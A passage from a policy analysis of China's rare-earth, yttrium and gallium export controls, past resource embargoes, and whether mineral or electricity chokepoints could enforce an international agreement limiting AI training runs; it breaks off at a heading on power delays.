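News reports of a "suspension" can therefore mislead. The April 2025 licensing rule is not among the six notices that MOFCOM paused, and Silverado Policy Accelerator (2026), an American research group that tracks Chinese trade data, finds that the latest extension of the pause also leaves the rule in place. The rule has been in force for 20 months, and nearly all the shortages described below come from it or from the controls on Japan.

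### Notice 61 and its AI clause

The rule on foreign-made goods is an extraterritorial control, meaning it also binds foreign firms trading goods made outside the country that issued it. The United States already had such a control for chips. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a company outside China would need a Chinese permit to send a listed foreign-made item to another country if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the item's value. The list covers certain magnets, parts that contain them, and sputtering targets, which are slabs of metal that chip factories vaporise to deposit thin films.

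Two further provisions have no minimum value. One covers listed items of Chinese origin that a foreign company re-exports. It took effect at once, and China suspended it after a month. The other, as Evenett describes it, covers items made abroad with Chinese techniques for mining, refining or magnet-making. The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025 but did not take effect.

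The 0.1 per cent threshold is a share of the item's value, so more expensive items can contain more rare earths before they need a permit. A $200 motor reaches the threshold with 20 cents' worth of listed rare earths, while a $200,000 server would need $200 worth. The high estimate used earlier, 5 grams of rare earths per server, would be worth less than $6 even at the inflated European price of yttrium in November 2026. The finished server would fall far below the threshold, although the magnet assembly inside its hard disk might need a permit when the manufacturer shipped that part.

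Evenett cites an assessment that the rule could have required Chinese approval for an American company to export an American-made processor to an American laboratory. The rule's wording only weakly supports this. Processors are not on the list, and one worth $20,000 would need to contain $20 of listed rare earths to qualify as a product built from them. The notice also does not specify whether to value the metals at Chinese or foreign prices. Yttrium's two prices differ more than a hundredfold, so a product containing it could be exempt under one price and need a permit under the other.

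The paragraph on end uses matters most for AI. MOFCOM would in principle refuse permits for military users. It would decide case by case on items for developing or producing logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips of 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials to make these chips. The same would apply to items for AI research "with potential military uses". No other Chinese mineral control described here mentions AI.

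The "case by case" wording fell short of a ban and would have let officials approve one chip factory while keeping another waiting. The AI wording also left them wide discretion. A general-purpose model that writes software could have military uses, so officials could have applied the wording to almost any large developer or to none.

The controls would have been awkward to apply directly to AI research, however, because AI developers buy servers, not magnets or sputtering targets. The licence applications would come from companies that make motors, disks and chip-making machines, and a disk maker often doesn't know which of its products will end up in a training cluster. A supplier of magnets for lithography machines knows its customer much better, so the chip wording would probably have mattered more than the AI wording. Even the chip wording would not have singled out AI hardware. Nearly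 all AI accelerators are more advanced than 14 nanometres, but so are the processors in recent phones and laptops. The 256-layer limit describes flash storage, not the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors.

### The yttrium shortage

Unlike Notice 61, the April 2025 licensing rules were really tested. Their effect on yttrium, which protects turbine blades and the chambers of chip-etching machines, is close to a natural experiment. China imposed the same rule on all buyers at once, then supplied them very unevenly. A fall in Chinese output would have hit every customer, so the differences probably came from licensing.

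China's exports of critical raw materials to almost all countries fell sharply in 2025, according to EUISS (2026), the EU's foreign-policy research institute. Yttrium exports to countries other than the United States fell by about 30 per cent, according to customs data through September that Jackson, Lampert and colleagues reported for Reuters. But Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China’s Yttrium Exports Remained Depressed in Q2 2026* (2026) shows that China's total yttrium exports were close to normal again by the last quarter of 2025, with large recoveries in shipments to Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

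The recovery did not extend to the United States. In the eight months after the controls began, China shipped it 17 tonnes of yttrium products, down 95 per cent from 333 tonnes in the eight months before. Reuters interviewed 14 executives, traders, analysts and officials for *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce* (The Nation Thailand, 2026), which reported that the price of yttrium had risen to about 69 times its level a year earlier. Two North American companies that buy yttrium for coatings had temporarily halted production, and one of them was turning away small and foreign customers to save material for its biggest ones, including engine makers. But the shortage had not yet stopped production of jet engines or chips.

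Shipments after that were erratic. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that China sent the United States about 20 tonnes in February 2026, and 虎嗅网 reports about 60 tonnes of oxide in March and none in May or June. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026) records 29 tonnes in July. The average before the controls was about 42 tonnes a month. Another sizeable shipment followed in September, but the year's total remained well below normal.

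Japan became the next target in January 2026, after its prime minister's remarks about a Taiwan emergency. China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan and in February put 20 Japanese organisations on its control list. In the first nine months of 2026 it sent Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide, compared with 887 tonnes in the same months of 2025. Meanwhile, South Korea, which has a similar chip industry, received more controlled rare-earth compounds and metals than it had historically, so China was restricting supply selectively.

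Evenett's study reaches a different conclusion on Japan, finding no support in the data for claims that China cut off Japanese buyers. The disagreement comes mostly from what each study counts. Evenett covers metals and finished magnets from November 2025 to April 2026, starting two months before China's controls on exports to Japan, and leaves out oxides. Silverado includes oxides and carbonates, the forms in which most yttrium is shipped. The studies can both be right, because Japan received 50 per cent more magnets than its four-year average while its imports of yttrium oxide nearly stopped. Because Evenett leaves out oxides, the finding that the United States received "not a single kilogramme" of yttrium also holds only for the metal.

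Even favoured buyers faced high prices. In November 2026, yttrium oxide sold for about $1,150 a kilogram in Europe, one of the best-supplied regions, compared with roughly $9 in China. The European price may reflect a few purchases by desperate buyers, and companies with regular licensed deliveries could well have paid less. Still, a smuggler could have sold a kilogram there for about 125 times its cost in China, and such a wide gap could hardly last if much yttrium were being smuggled out.

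### Why engine and chip factories kept running

The 95 per cent cut stopped surprisingly little production, partly because buyers had stocks. The US shortfall over the eight months was 316 tonnes, or about seven and a half months' supply at the old rate. Industry sources told Jackson and colleagues that yttrium stocks outside China would last one to twelve months, and one trader's stock had already fallen from 200 tonnes to 5. Only the higher estimates would cover the shortfall, so stocks alone probably do not explain why so little production stopped.

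Rationing made supplies last longer. When coating firms served engine makers first, the shortage fell on smaller customers, whose troubles attract less attention. The 17 tonnes that did arrive could also fully supply any group of users that had needed 5 per cent of the old total, provided those users were served first. A chip company paying the market price, however high, might well be served first, and so might an AI company's suppliers.

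Indirect imports are harder to measure. Traders who could have rerouted yttrium to the United States mostly did not, because they feared that China would restrict their own supplies. An American official told Reuters that many companies bought scandium through third countries until China required applicants to name the end user.

Japan's experience suggests that such routes never close entirely. Its total imports of yttrium oxide fell by about 70 per cent to 294 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, and China shipped only 18 tonnes of that directly. Suppliers in South Korea, the United States and elsewhere must have provided most of the remaining 276 tonnes, roughly three times what Japan had bought outside China a year before. Because China has about 99 per cent of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths, the group that includes yttrium, much of this material probably came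 from China indirectly or from old stocks. Japan's import price in September was 64 times the previous year's, according to 吳 (2026), in *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方*.

Buyers can also get around the controls by importing processed or finished goods. A foreign factory can buy yttrium in the exempt coating powders, though it must first test and approve the new powder. Magnets enter the United States inside other products in large quantities. In 2025 the country imported about 369,000 electric vehicles from Mexico, Germany, South Korea and Sweden, none of which makes the relevant magnets at scale. Assuming one motor per car and the Center on Global Energy Policy's figure of 1 to 2 kilograms of magnets per motor, those cars contained about 370 to 740 tonnes of magnets. That is roughly 5 to 11 per cent of China's direct magnet shipments to the United States, which averaged about 6,800 tonnes a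 year between January 2023 and April 2026.

In November 2026, the Japanese memory maker Kioxia and the engine-parts maker IHI both said that the shortage had not interrupted production, though they worried about their stocks. A month earlier, EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Japanese car, defence and chip output could suffer within months. Japan's industry minister denied it. Japan keeps the size of its rare-metal reserves secret, so outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

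### Car makers and gallium buyers

Under the same April 2025 rule, carmakers ran out of magnets much sooner than engine makers ran out of yttrium. Chinese magnet exports almost stopped in May. Suzuki suspended production of one model in Japan, and carmakers in India cut output. Evenett notes that some manufacturers had only about a week's stock of magnets. This largely explains why they stopped within weeks, while engine makers with months of yttrium were still working the following winter.

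The stoppages were also brief. Magnet shipments to the United States reached 619 tonnes in July, up 75.5 per cent on June and slightly above the previous year, according to S&P Global's *Chinese exports of rare earth magnets rebound in July* (2025). By then Washington had negotiated a 90-day truce to get exports moving. China had required export licences for a component that thousands of manufacturers use, and those with the smallest stocks stopped production first, whatever their governments had done. Nothing suggests that China was targeting small-car production in India.

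China's exports later became selective by destination, though only mildly for magnets. From November 2025 to April 2026, China exported 25 per cent more magnets than its average for the same months of the previous four years. The European Union received 36 per cent more and the United States 9 per cent less. Evenett suggests that the US decline may be delayed punishment for the trade war, but warns that shipments also depend on demand and that smuggling or false customs codes would distort the figures. The 9 per cent decline could easily have a cause other than Chinese policy, but the near-disappearance of yttrium shipments could not.

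Prices are the clearest evidence that suspending China's ban on gallium sales to the United States did not restore a normal market. The price outside China reached a record in April 2026, five months after the suspension, and in November gallium still cost about 12 times as much abroad as in China. This was probably because the 2023 licences remained and buyers expected the ban to return. An American chip company can now legally receive Chinese gallium, but only for civilian use, with a permit, and on terms that China renews two months at a time.

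Price gaps like these also favour Chinese manufacturers. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025) lists low prices at home and high prices abroad among the aims of the controls, because they encourage companies to do more processing in China. For example, Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese materials firm, had planned to buy yttrium in China, process it in Japan into a coating material for chip-making equipment, and sell that back to Chinese customers. It opened a sales office in Shenyang in April 2026, but by August it had no yttrium to spare for China and was warning that the office might close. Its Chinese rivals are now trying to win those customers. China may therefore want to keep some of its controls whatever foreign governments do, which would make them less useful as a penalty that ends when the target complies.

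High prices have not yet brought much new yttrium. The US government has committed more than $7.3 billion in capital to rare earths, according to CSIS. But the Australian company Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028, and the French company Solvay expects raw material from Brazil starting that year. USA Rare Earth delivered a first batch from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026, mainly for customers to test. Investors have good reason to hesitate, since China could lower the price by approving more export licences. A 15-year purchase contract for USA Rare Earth's Brazilian mine guarantees minimum prices for four magnet metals but not for yttrium.

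### Could China have singled out AI?

China showed that it can target a single country, but targeting a single industry is harder. Scandium is the closest thing to a test case. American chip makers reported delays in getting new scandium licences in early 2026, and an American official told Reuters, "it is precisely the semi industry being targeted", though that was one official's theory. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said the scandium went into parts for almost every 5G phone and base station. If China was targeting chips, the delays affected phones at least as much as AI.

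The ban on American military users is another restriction by purpose, and it has badly disrupted civilian business too. One large American company with both military and civilian business was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month in the spring of 2026 because it could not get rare-earth licences, according to a Reuters report that 虎嗅网 summarises. Suppliers' fear of resale has also held up legal civilian orders. A ban on AI uses would cause more disruption of this kind, because defence contractors are at least a recognisable group of companies, whereas the factories that make AI accelerators also make processors for phones, cars and games consoles.

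Cutting off mineral exports to the United States does little to reduce the supply of AI chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. To deny American developers new chips by restricting minerals, China would have to restrict exports to those suppliers too, or revive Notice 61 and persuade foreign companies to obey it. Either course would involve governments that had broken no agreement.

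China's most precise tool is probably a list of named companies, like the one it used against Japan. China could refuse magnets to a single maker of lithography machines, or yttrium to the firms that coat etching chambers. This would slow production of all advanced chips, including AI accelerators, but only after stocks ran down. China could spare other users by refusing only the material meant for AI, but those users would have plenty to resell, and AI needs so little that modest resales could supply it.

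## Past resource embargoes and how buyers escaped them

Japan received hardly any Chinese yttrium in the first nine months of 2026, yet its prime minister has refused to retract the remarks about Taiwan that started the dispute. That dispute is still going on, so older embargoes that are over are a better test of two premises in the argument for enforcement: that withholding a resource changes a government's policy, and that the target cannot replace the resource in time.

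### How often sanctions work

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott made the best-known count of economic sanctions in their book *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning government wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed to that outcome. They multiplied the two scores and called a product of 9 or more a success. The 1990 edition has 40 successes in 115 cases and the 2007 edition has 70 in 204, about a third in each.

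In the 2007 edition, about half of the attempts to obtain a modest policy change succeeded, compared with about 30 per cent of the attempts to obtain a major one. A government that thinks its security depends on leading in AI would see giving up a large training run as a major change, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4 per cent of all 115 cases. He concluded that military force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had made no demonstrable concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were impossible to judge.

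Much of this gap comes from different definitions of success. Hufbauer and his co-authors give sanctions credit for contributing to a result, whereas Pape gives credit only when nothing else explains the result better. An AI agreement would presumably combine several penalties, so an embargo that only contributed to the result would still be useful. But if a plan relied on gallium or magnets alone, we should expect a success rate closer to Pape's figure.

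Both counts consist mainly of sanctions that governments imposed. Drezner argued in an earlier article, *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), that this leaves out many successes, because a target that expects to give way has good reason to do so before the sanctions start. Suppose a government threatens 100 others and 40 concede at once. It imposes sanctions on the remaining 60, and 20 of those concede. Counting only the imposed sanctions gives a success rate of one in three, but the policy as a whole worked 60 times out of 100.

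Drezner's argument is the most encouraging one for an AI agreement, because the agreement's penalties would serve as threats from the day it was signed. However, many of his cases were American disputes with smaller trading partners over issues like labour and environmental rules. China and the United States are similarly powerful rivals, and each would worry that giving way once would lead to further demands.

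### The oil embargo of 1973

On 17 October 1973, while Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria, Arab oil ministers cut exports by 5 per cent and recommended an embargo on Israel's allies. Two days later, President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in aid to Israel. Libya stopped selling oil to the United States the same day, and the other Arab exporters followed the next day, according to the chronology *October 17, 1973*. They also embargoed the Netherlands, Portugal, South Africa and Rhodesia. The ministers demanded that Israel leave the territory it had captured in 1967 and said they would keep cutting output until it did.

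Daniel Yergin's *The Prize* estimates that at the worst point, in December, the non-communist world was short of about 4.4 million barrels a day, or 9 per cent of its earlier supply. The producers could not confine that shortage to the countries they had embargoed, because oil companies sent those countries Iranian and other non-Arab oil and sent Arab oil elsewhere, which spread the loss fairly evenly. Resources' *Forty years later an oil crisis retrospective* calls the selective embargo "largely symbolic" and treats the price rise by the wider oil cartel, OPEC, as a separate economic decision. The general production cuts and a price that had quadrupled by March 1974 caused the economic damage, which also affected friendly and neutral countries.

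The Arab producers got part of what they wanted. By 18 January 1974 the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had negotiated an Israeli withdrawal from parts of Sinai. The promise of a settlement between Israel and Syria was enough for the producers to lift the embargo in March, according to a U.S. State Department history page. In May Israel also agreed to pull back from a small part of the Golan Heights, but it did not return to the 1967 lines. The war had left Israeli and Egyptian troops entangled on both sides of the Suez Canal, and both governments needed to separate them with or without an embargo, so Pape would presumably credit the fighting for the Sinai withdrawal.

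Countries outside the war gave way more easily. In November 1973 the European Community and Japan issued statements urging Israel to withdraw from occupied territory, and oil producers eased their supply cuts for most of these countries. The statements required little of the governments that issued them and did not change Israel's position.

New supply came too late to help buyers during the embargo, which lasted five months. The US Congress approved a pipeline across Alaska in November 1973, to a field that drillers had found in 1968, but oil didn't flow through it until 1977. Importing countries founded the IEA in 1974 and agreed to hold emergency stocks, which could protect them only against later embargoes. In the short term, they escaped by rerouting cargoes and burning less oil.

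Rerouting is harder with rare earths, because China does most of the refining and there is no large pool of non-Chinese material to swap. Stockpiles give buyers time, though they don't solve the problem. American engine makers and Japanese chip suppliers have used theirs to keep working through many months of shortage, and the dispute in 1974 was over within five months. Camba (2025) therefore goes too far in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis* by arguing that control of processing creates production bottlenecks that stockpiles cannot relieve.

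### Western technology controls on the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) lasted far longer. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 and closed it in 1994. Its members, eventually 17 of them, agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian technology with military uses. They promised not to sell these to the Soviet bloc unless every member approved an exception, but in the 1970s they approved most of the exceptions that members requested.

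CoCom was meant to keep Soviet forces technically behind, much as the American chip controls are meant to preserve a lead over China. It made no demand that Moscow could have met, so it could not win a concession.

The Soviet Union adapted by copying, spying and buying through intermediaries. In the 1960s its planners decided to base a family of computers on IBM's System/360. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, with controllers supplied by the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. The public learned of the sale only in 1987. Simpler goods were easier to replace. In 1962 the NATO countries agreed, at American urging, to stop selling the Soviet Union wide steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. Soviet mills learned to make the pipe, and the pipeline opened about a year late.

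Computers were different because Western firms kept improving them. When the Soviet Union began producing copies of IBM's System/360 in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling its successor. The Soviet computer industry never caught up, although central planning may have held it back as much as CoCom did.

Minerals are more like steel pipe than computers. Yttrium oxide of a given purity will do the same job in ten years as it does today, whether it comes from China or Malaysia. A buyer of yttrium therefore has to catch up only once, rather than with every new generation as a buyer of chips does. A supplier can renew a chokepoint in chips through research, but a chokepoint in minerals weakens over time unless the supplier keeps its prices too low for rivals to survive.

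### The rare-earth dispute of 2010

*Market structure and economic sanctions* (Gholz and Hughes, 2021) treats China's pressure on Japan in 2010 as a best case, in which sanctions should have been effective. China supplied more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, Japan took about half of China's exports, and Beijing did not need help from other governments.

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler rammed Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim (the Senkaku to Japan, the Diaoyu to China). Japan detained the captain, and China demanded his release. Rare-earth shipments to Japan reportedly stopped on 21 September. Three days later Japan released the captain without charge.

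The fear of a shortage at most added to the pressure on Japan, which gave way three days into the embargo. Japanese users probably had several months of stock, as Yuasa reported in *Traders* (2010), so factories were not about to run out. China had also cancelled official meetings and arrested four Japanese citizens.

Japan conceded nothing on the larger question of who owns the islands, and in 2012 it effectively nationalised them. Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*, therefore calls the use of rare earths as a bargaining chip a failure. Japan's one concession, releasing the captain, did not bring quick relief either. The stoppage lasted nearly two months, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012), so most of it came after the release. A government that watched this would doubt that complying restores supply.

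Chinese officials denied any embargo, and scholars still disagree about whether there was one. Japan's trade ministry surveyed 152 firms that October, and 66 replied. All 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported some difficulty, as Vekasi notes. A quarter faced new licensing procedures they could not fulfil, 35 per cent had exports refused at Chinese customs, and 45 per cent had goods held in the customs area. These firms had an interest in getting their government to act, but their accounts are specific and consistent with one another.

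In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston used Japanese customs data to test the claim that China had embargoed rare-earth exports to Japan. Four ports handled most of Japan's rare-earth imports, and customs divided the goods into six categories, which gives 24 figures a month. An embargo ordered from Beijing should have pushed nearly all of them down together, but 46 per cent rose from August to September, 17 per cent from September to October, and 41 per cent in November. In about two-thirds of the comparisons, a fall at one port did not coincide with a fall at another. Johnston concluded that if China's leaders did order an embargo, it was carried out very unevenly.

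The October figures fit an embargo better than he allows. The September figures are of little use because goods that left China before the 21st kept arriving for several days. In October, the first full month, only about four of the 24 figures rose. But China had announced in July that it was cutting its export quotas for the rest of the year by 72 per cent, and exporters running out of quota would have caused a similar fall. However, traders told Yuasa that only shipments to Japan had stopped, which a general quota can't explain. Officials probably held up shipments to Japan, but it is unclear who gave the order and how firmly it was enforced.

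That uncertainty would be a serious flaw in an AI agreement, because the target has to know what a penalty is for. By denying the embargo, China avoided a legal dispute over it, but the denial also prevented China from stating its terms.

The dispute and the shrinking quotas caused a panic. Dysprosium is a rare earth that keeps magnets working at high temperatures, and the price of its oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011 (Sanderson 2026, *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*). The United States, the EU and Japan filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012. The WTO ruled against China's export quotas and duties, and its Appellate Body upheld the ruling on 7 August 2014. The judges did not rule on the alleged embargo. China dropped the quotas and duties in 2015, nearly five years after the trawler incident, which was far too late to help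 a buyer with a few months of stock.

### Japan's diversification and the shortage of 2026

Japan started looking for other suppliers at once. In 2011 its state minerals agency, JOGMEC, put $250 million into Lynas, a company that mines rare earths in Australia and refines them in Malaysia. Vekasi measures the effect on supplier diversity with an index that runs from 0, for a single supplier, to 1, for many equal ones. Japan and the United States both scored about 0.2 from 2005 to 2009. In 2013 and 2014 Japan scored about 0.6 and the United States about 0.4.

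The two countries faced the same quotas and prices, but only Japan had faced political pressure, which Vekasi argues explains the difference. One of the two sharp rises in Japan's score slightly weakens this argument, because it came in February 2009, well before the dispute. Still, the comparison suggests that a supplier who uses a chokepoint loses it sooner, because buyers tolerate dependence for longer when nobody threatens them.

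China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the following decade, and Japan became the standard example of a successful escape. China then imposed new controls in 2026. 华侨网's *日本：这四个月，从中国进口，零* (2026) reprints the newspaper Nikkei's comparison of Japan's imports in the first half of 2026 with those in the first half of 2024, before China's licensing rules. Imports of an iron alloy that supplies dysprosium for magnets fell by 82 per cent to 13 tonnes. Imports of yttrium oxide fell by 74 per cent to 204 tonnes, below the previous low of 235 tonnes in early 2013.

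Japan bought yttrium from 12 countries and territories other than China in those six months, up from three in 2024, but still could not find enough. It also bought some dysprosium from Vietnam. Japan had spent 15 years diversifying its supply and was the country best prepared for a Chinese cut-off, but it lost about three-quarters of its yttrium.

The 60 per cent figure had hidden this weakness because it counts all rare earths together by weight. Light rare earths such as cerium and neodymium make up most of the tonnage, and Lynas could supply those, but China still separated nearly all the heavy ones. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reports that light rare earths, which China does not control, have kept flowing to Japan in 2026 without major disruption. Chinese customs recorded no exports of the heavy rare earths dysprosium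 or terbium to Japan in the first part of the year. Nikkei's figures imply that a little of the dysprosium alloy arrived from China in March and April. The figures may differ because customs officials in the two countries classify the alloy differently.

The shortage has also spread to finished magnets. Evenett found that Japan received more of them than usual up to April 2026, but China's magnet exports to Japan fell 52.2 per cent year on year in July and 17.1 per cent in August, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

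So far China has won no visible concession. It wants the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, to retract her remarks, and she has refused. But in October China's foreign ministry gave a different official reason for the controls, saying they were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and its attempts to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). Japan could meet one of these demands without meeting the other. In the first half of the year, Japan's ambassador repeatedly asked for meetings at China's foreign ministry and did not get them.

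The pressure is having some effect in Japan. The head of Sumitomo Electric, a big buyer of tungsten, has said the government will need to talk to China if the shortage continues. By October Japanese officials were asking the United States to help persuade Beijing to relax the controls, according to EconoTimes. But stockpiles have so far prevented the factory closures that might force Takaichi to decide. AGC, which coats parts for chip-making machines with yttrium, said in August that its production was unaffected, and a manager at one maker of these machines said the shortage was not yet a major bottleneck. By July Proterial, a large magnet maker, could no longer get any export licences. Many other firms were running down their stockpiles to supply their main customers.

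### How long a replacement takes

Opening a new mine is the slowest way for a buyer to replace embargoed supply. The IEA has put the average time from discovery to first production at more than 16 years, though much of that is spent on exploration, permits and financing, and a company with a known deposit can move faster. Japan is also considering extracting rare earths from seabed mud near the Pacific island of Minamitorishima, and Prime Minister Takaichi wants an industrial-scale trial there in 2027.

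Refineries and magnet plants are quicker to build. JOGMEC first invested in heavy rare earths at Lynas in 2023, and in 2025 Lynas became the first company to produce separated dysprosium and terbium commercially outside China. That took about two years at a site that already had a refinery. In January 2023, the German company Vacuumschmelze signed a binding agreement to supply General Motors with magnets, and it opened its factory in South Carolina in 2025.

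Low prices are probably the main reason JOGMEC waited 12 years after first investing in Lynas to fund heavy rare earth production there, even though Lynas then took only two years to start it. Prices collapsed after 2011, and Molycorp, which had reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015. Few investors would build a refinery that was profitable only while China was withholding supplies. China can still undercut newcomers because tax rebates on magnet exports give its magnet makers a cost advantage, which Sanderson estimates at 13 per cent.

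Governments now try to remove this risk with price floors, which guarantee a producer a minimum price. In March 2026 Lynas, JOGMEC and the trading house Sojitz agreed on the sale of 5,000 tonnes a year of neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals, at no less than $110 a kilogram. In August 2025 the benchmark oxide price had been $88, a two-year high. At that price, the floor would add $22 a kilogram, or $110 million a year, to what the buyers pay. That is a small sum for a government, but the floor covers two metals that China does not restrict. Lynas also agreed to supply Japan with up to 75 per cent of its heavy rare-earth oxides.

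The new capacity is real but much smaller than the announcements suggest. The table uses Sanderson's figures from June 2026.

| Stage | Achieved | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Separating heavy rare earths | Lynas has produced dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia since 2025 | Lynas plans to process about 5,000 tonnes of feedstock a year; MP Materials was to start up a line in California from mid-2026 |
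| Making metals and alloys | Less Common Metals in Britain can make about 2,500 tonnes a year; MP Materials began selling magnet metal in 2025 | Less Common Metals is building a plant in France |
| Making magnets in the United States | Vacuumschmelze's factory opened in 2025 | Up to 50,000 tonnes a year by 2030 |
| Refining in France | Solvay runs a separation plant at La Rochelle | Expansion could meet 30 per cent of Europe's magnet demand by 2030 |

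Fifty thousand tonnes of magnet capacity would be about seven times the 6,800 tonnes of magnets that China has been shipping directly to the United States each year. Companies are unlikely to build all of that capacity, and they would struggle to find enough heavy rare earths if they did. Less Common Metals has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It can turn oxides into alloys, but it has few places to buy the oxides because Lynas is the only commercial source of separated dysprosium and terbium outside China.

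American allies are also coordinating their purchases and investments. The Minerals Security Partnership links the G7 countries with others in Asia and the Pacific, and in October 2025 the United States and Australia signed a deal to invest in mining, refining and manufacturing. In 2026 the G7 countries pledged to rely on no single country for more than 60 per cent of their rare earths by 2030. If they measure this by total weight, meeting the target would leave them roughly as dependent on one supplier as Japan was before it lost its yttrium supply. Britain's target is stricter, at least on paper, because it applies the same 60 per cent limit to each mineral separately.

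Stockpiles are the quickest defence. Japan's are designed to cover months of disruption, the EU is planning a pilot scheme, and Britain is still considering one. Recycling can help where scrap is plentiful. China has not shipped certain key forms of tungsten to Japan since January, but Mitsubishi Materials gets about 70 per cent of its tungsten from recycled material and aims for 100 per cent by 2030. Building up recycling also took years, as Japanese companies started investing in it after 2010.

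One weakness in China's position is that much of its heavy rare-earth ore comes from Myanmar, the world's biggest source. For now this does little to help foreign buyers, because the ore must be refined and nearly all the refineries for it are in China.

### Whether five years would be enough

China's hold on heavy rare earths will probably last until about 2030. Lynas and Solvay both expect to bring new yttrium to market around 2028, but they will then have to increase output, and customers will have to test the material. China's hold could last several years longer if it lowers prices and projects fail. Small, cheap magnets, such as those in car seat motors, may keep coming from China even longer.

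AI companies could escape a rare earth embargo sooner than most buyers because they need so little. At the high estimate used earlier, a year's worth of AI servers needs 30 tonnes of rare earths, little more than 1 per cent of the alloy capacity of Less Common Metals alone. Chip factories also need modest amounts of yttrium and specialised magnets. The first new plants could therefore meet AI's needs long before those of the car industry.

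A chokepoint that lasts only until 2030 might still be useful, because AI develops so fast. Five years is longer than the time since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Up to 2024, the computing used in the largest training runs grew at least fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a developer who starts with runs of 10²⁵ operations would reach 10²⁸ after five years, above every ceiling in the proposed agreements. Slowing this growth for even two or three years might give governments time to work out better controls.

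The useful period is shorter than the life of the chokepoint, however, because stocks and production times delay the effect. The period in which an embargo reduces the number of new chips is roughly

W = T − S − D

where T is the time until other suppliers can replace the mineral, S is how long stocks last, and D is the delay between a shortage at the factory and a fall in finished accelerators. Suppose that replacement supplies arrive in mid-2030, stocks last a year and the delay is six months. An embargo that began now would have about two years of effect. If governments took until mid-2028 to sign an agreement and the first breach came straight away, only about six months would be left.

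A state that expected such an agreement could further shorten the time the supplier's leverage lasts by stockpiling during the negotiations. The supplier could make its leverage last longer by not using the chokepoint in other disputes, but it is probably too late for that with heavy rare earths, since China has already used them against both the United States and Japan.

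## Who can limit the electricity that AI uses

Unlike a mineral embargo, a power cut would affect AI chips already installed. A data centre that loses its supply stops computing once its backup generators run out of fuel, so a state that could cut the power could interrupt a training run. Power is a bottleneck for AI in the United States and parts of Europe, but outside suppliers probably could not use it as a chokepoint against the United States or China.

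### From the generator to the data centre

Electricity reaches an AI server in five stages.

1. A power station generates it, and a transformer raises the voltage, because high-voltage lines lose less energy over long distances.
2. Transmission lines carry it to the region where the data centre stands.
3. The grid operator connects the site, after checking that the extra load will not overload lines or leave other customers short.
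4. More transformers, at a substation and on the site, lower the voltage again.
5. If the supply fails, batteries take over at once and diesel or gas generators then replace them.

A developer can build a data center in two or three years, but getting power to it often takes longer. The IEA estimates that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies and that waits for critical grid components have doubled in three years (cited in Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about 128 weeks in mid-2025.

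Buyers of gas turbines also face a long wait. Orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. GE Vernova, the American turbine maker, expected to end that year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, and planned to build about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026. At that rate, a new customer would wait about four years unless others cancelled.

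The longest queue is for grid connections. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. This includes wind farms, solar plants and batteries as well as data centres, and it overstates what will be built because developers tend to apply in several places and build in one. The IEA thinks better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could bring up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects onto the grid in the near term. So much of the delay comes from procedures, which a government can change faster than it can build a line.

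American developers who build their own gas plants to avoid the grid have to install 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than they need, partly because an AI data centre's load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. They then have to wait for turbines instead of a grid connection. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that only about a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building.

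### How much the delays matter

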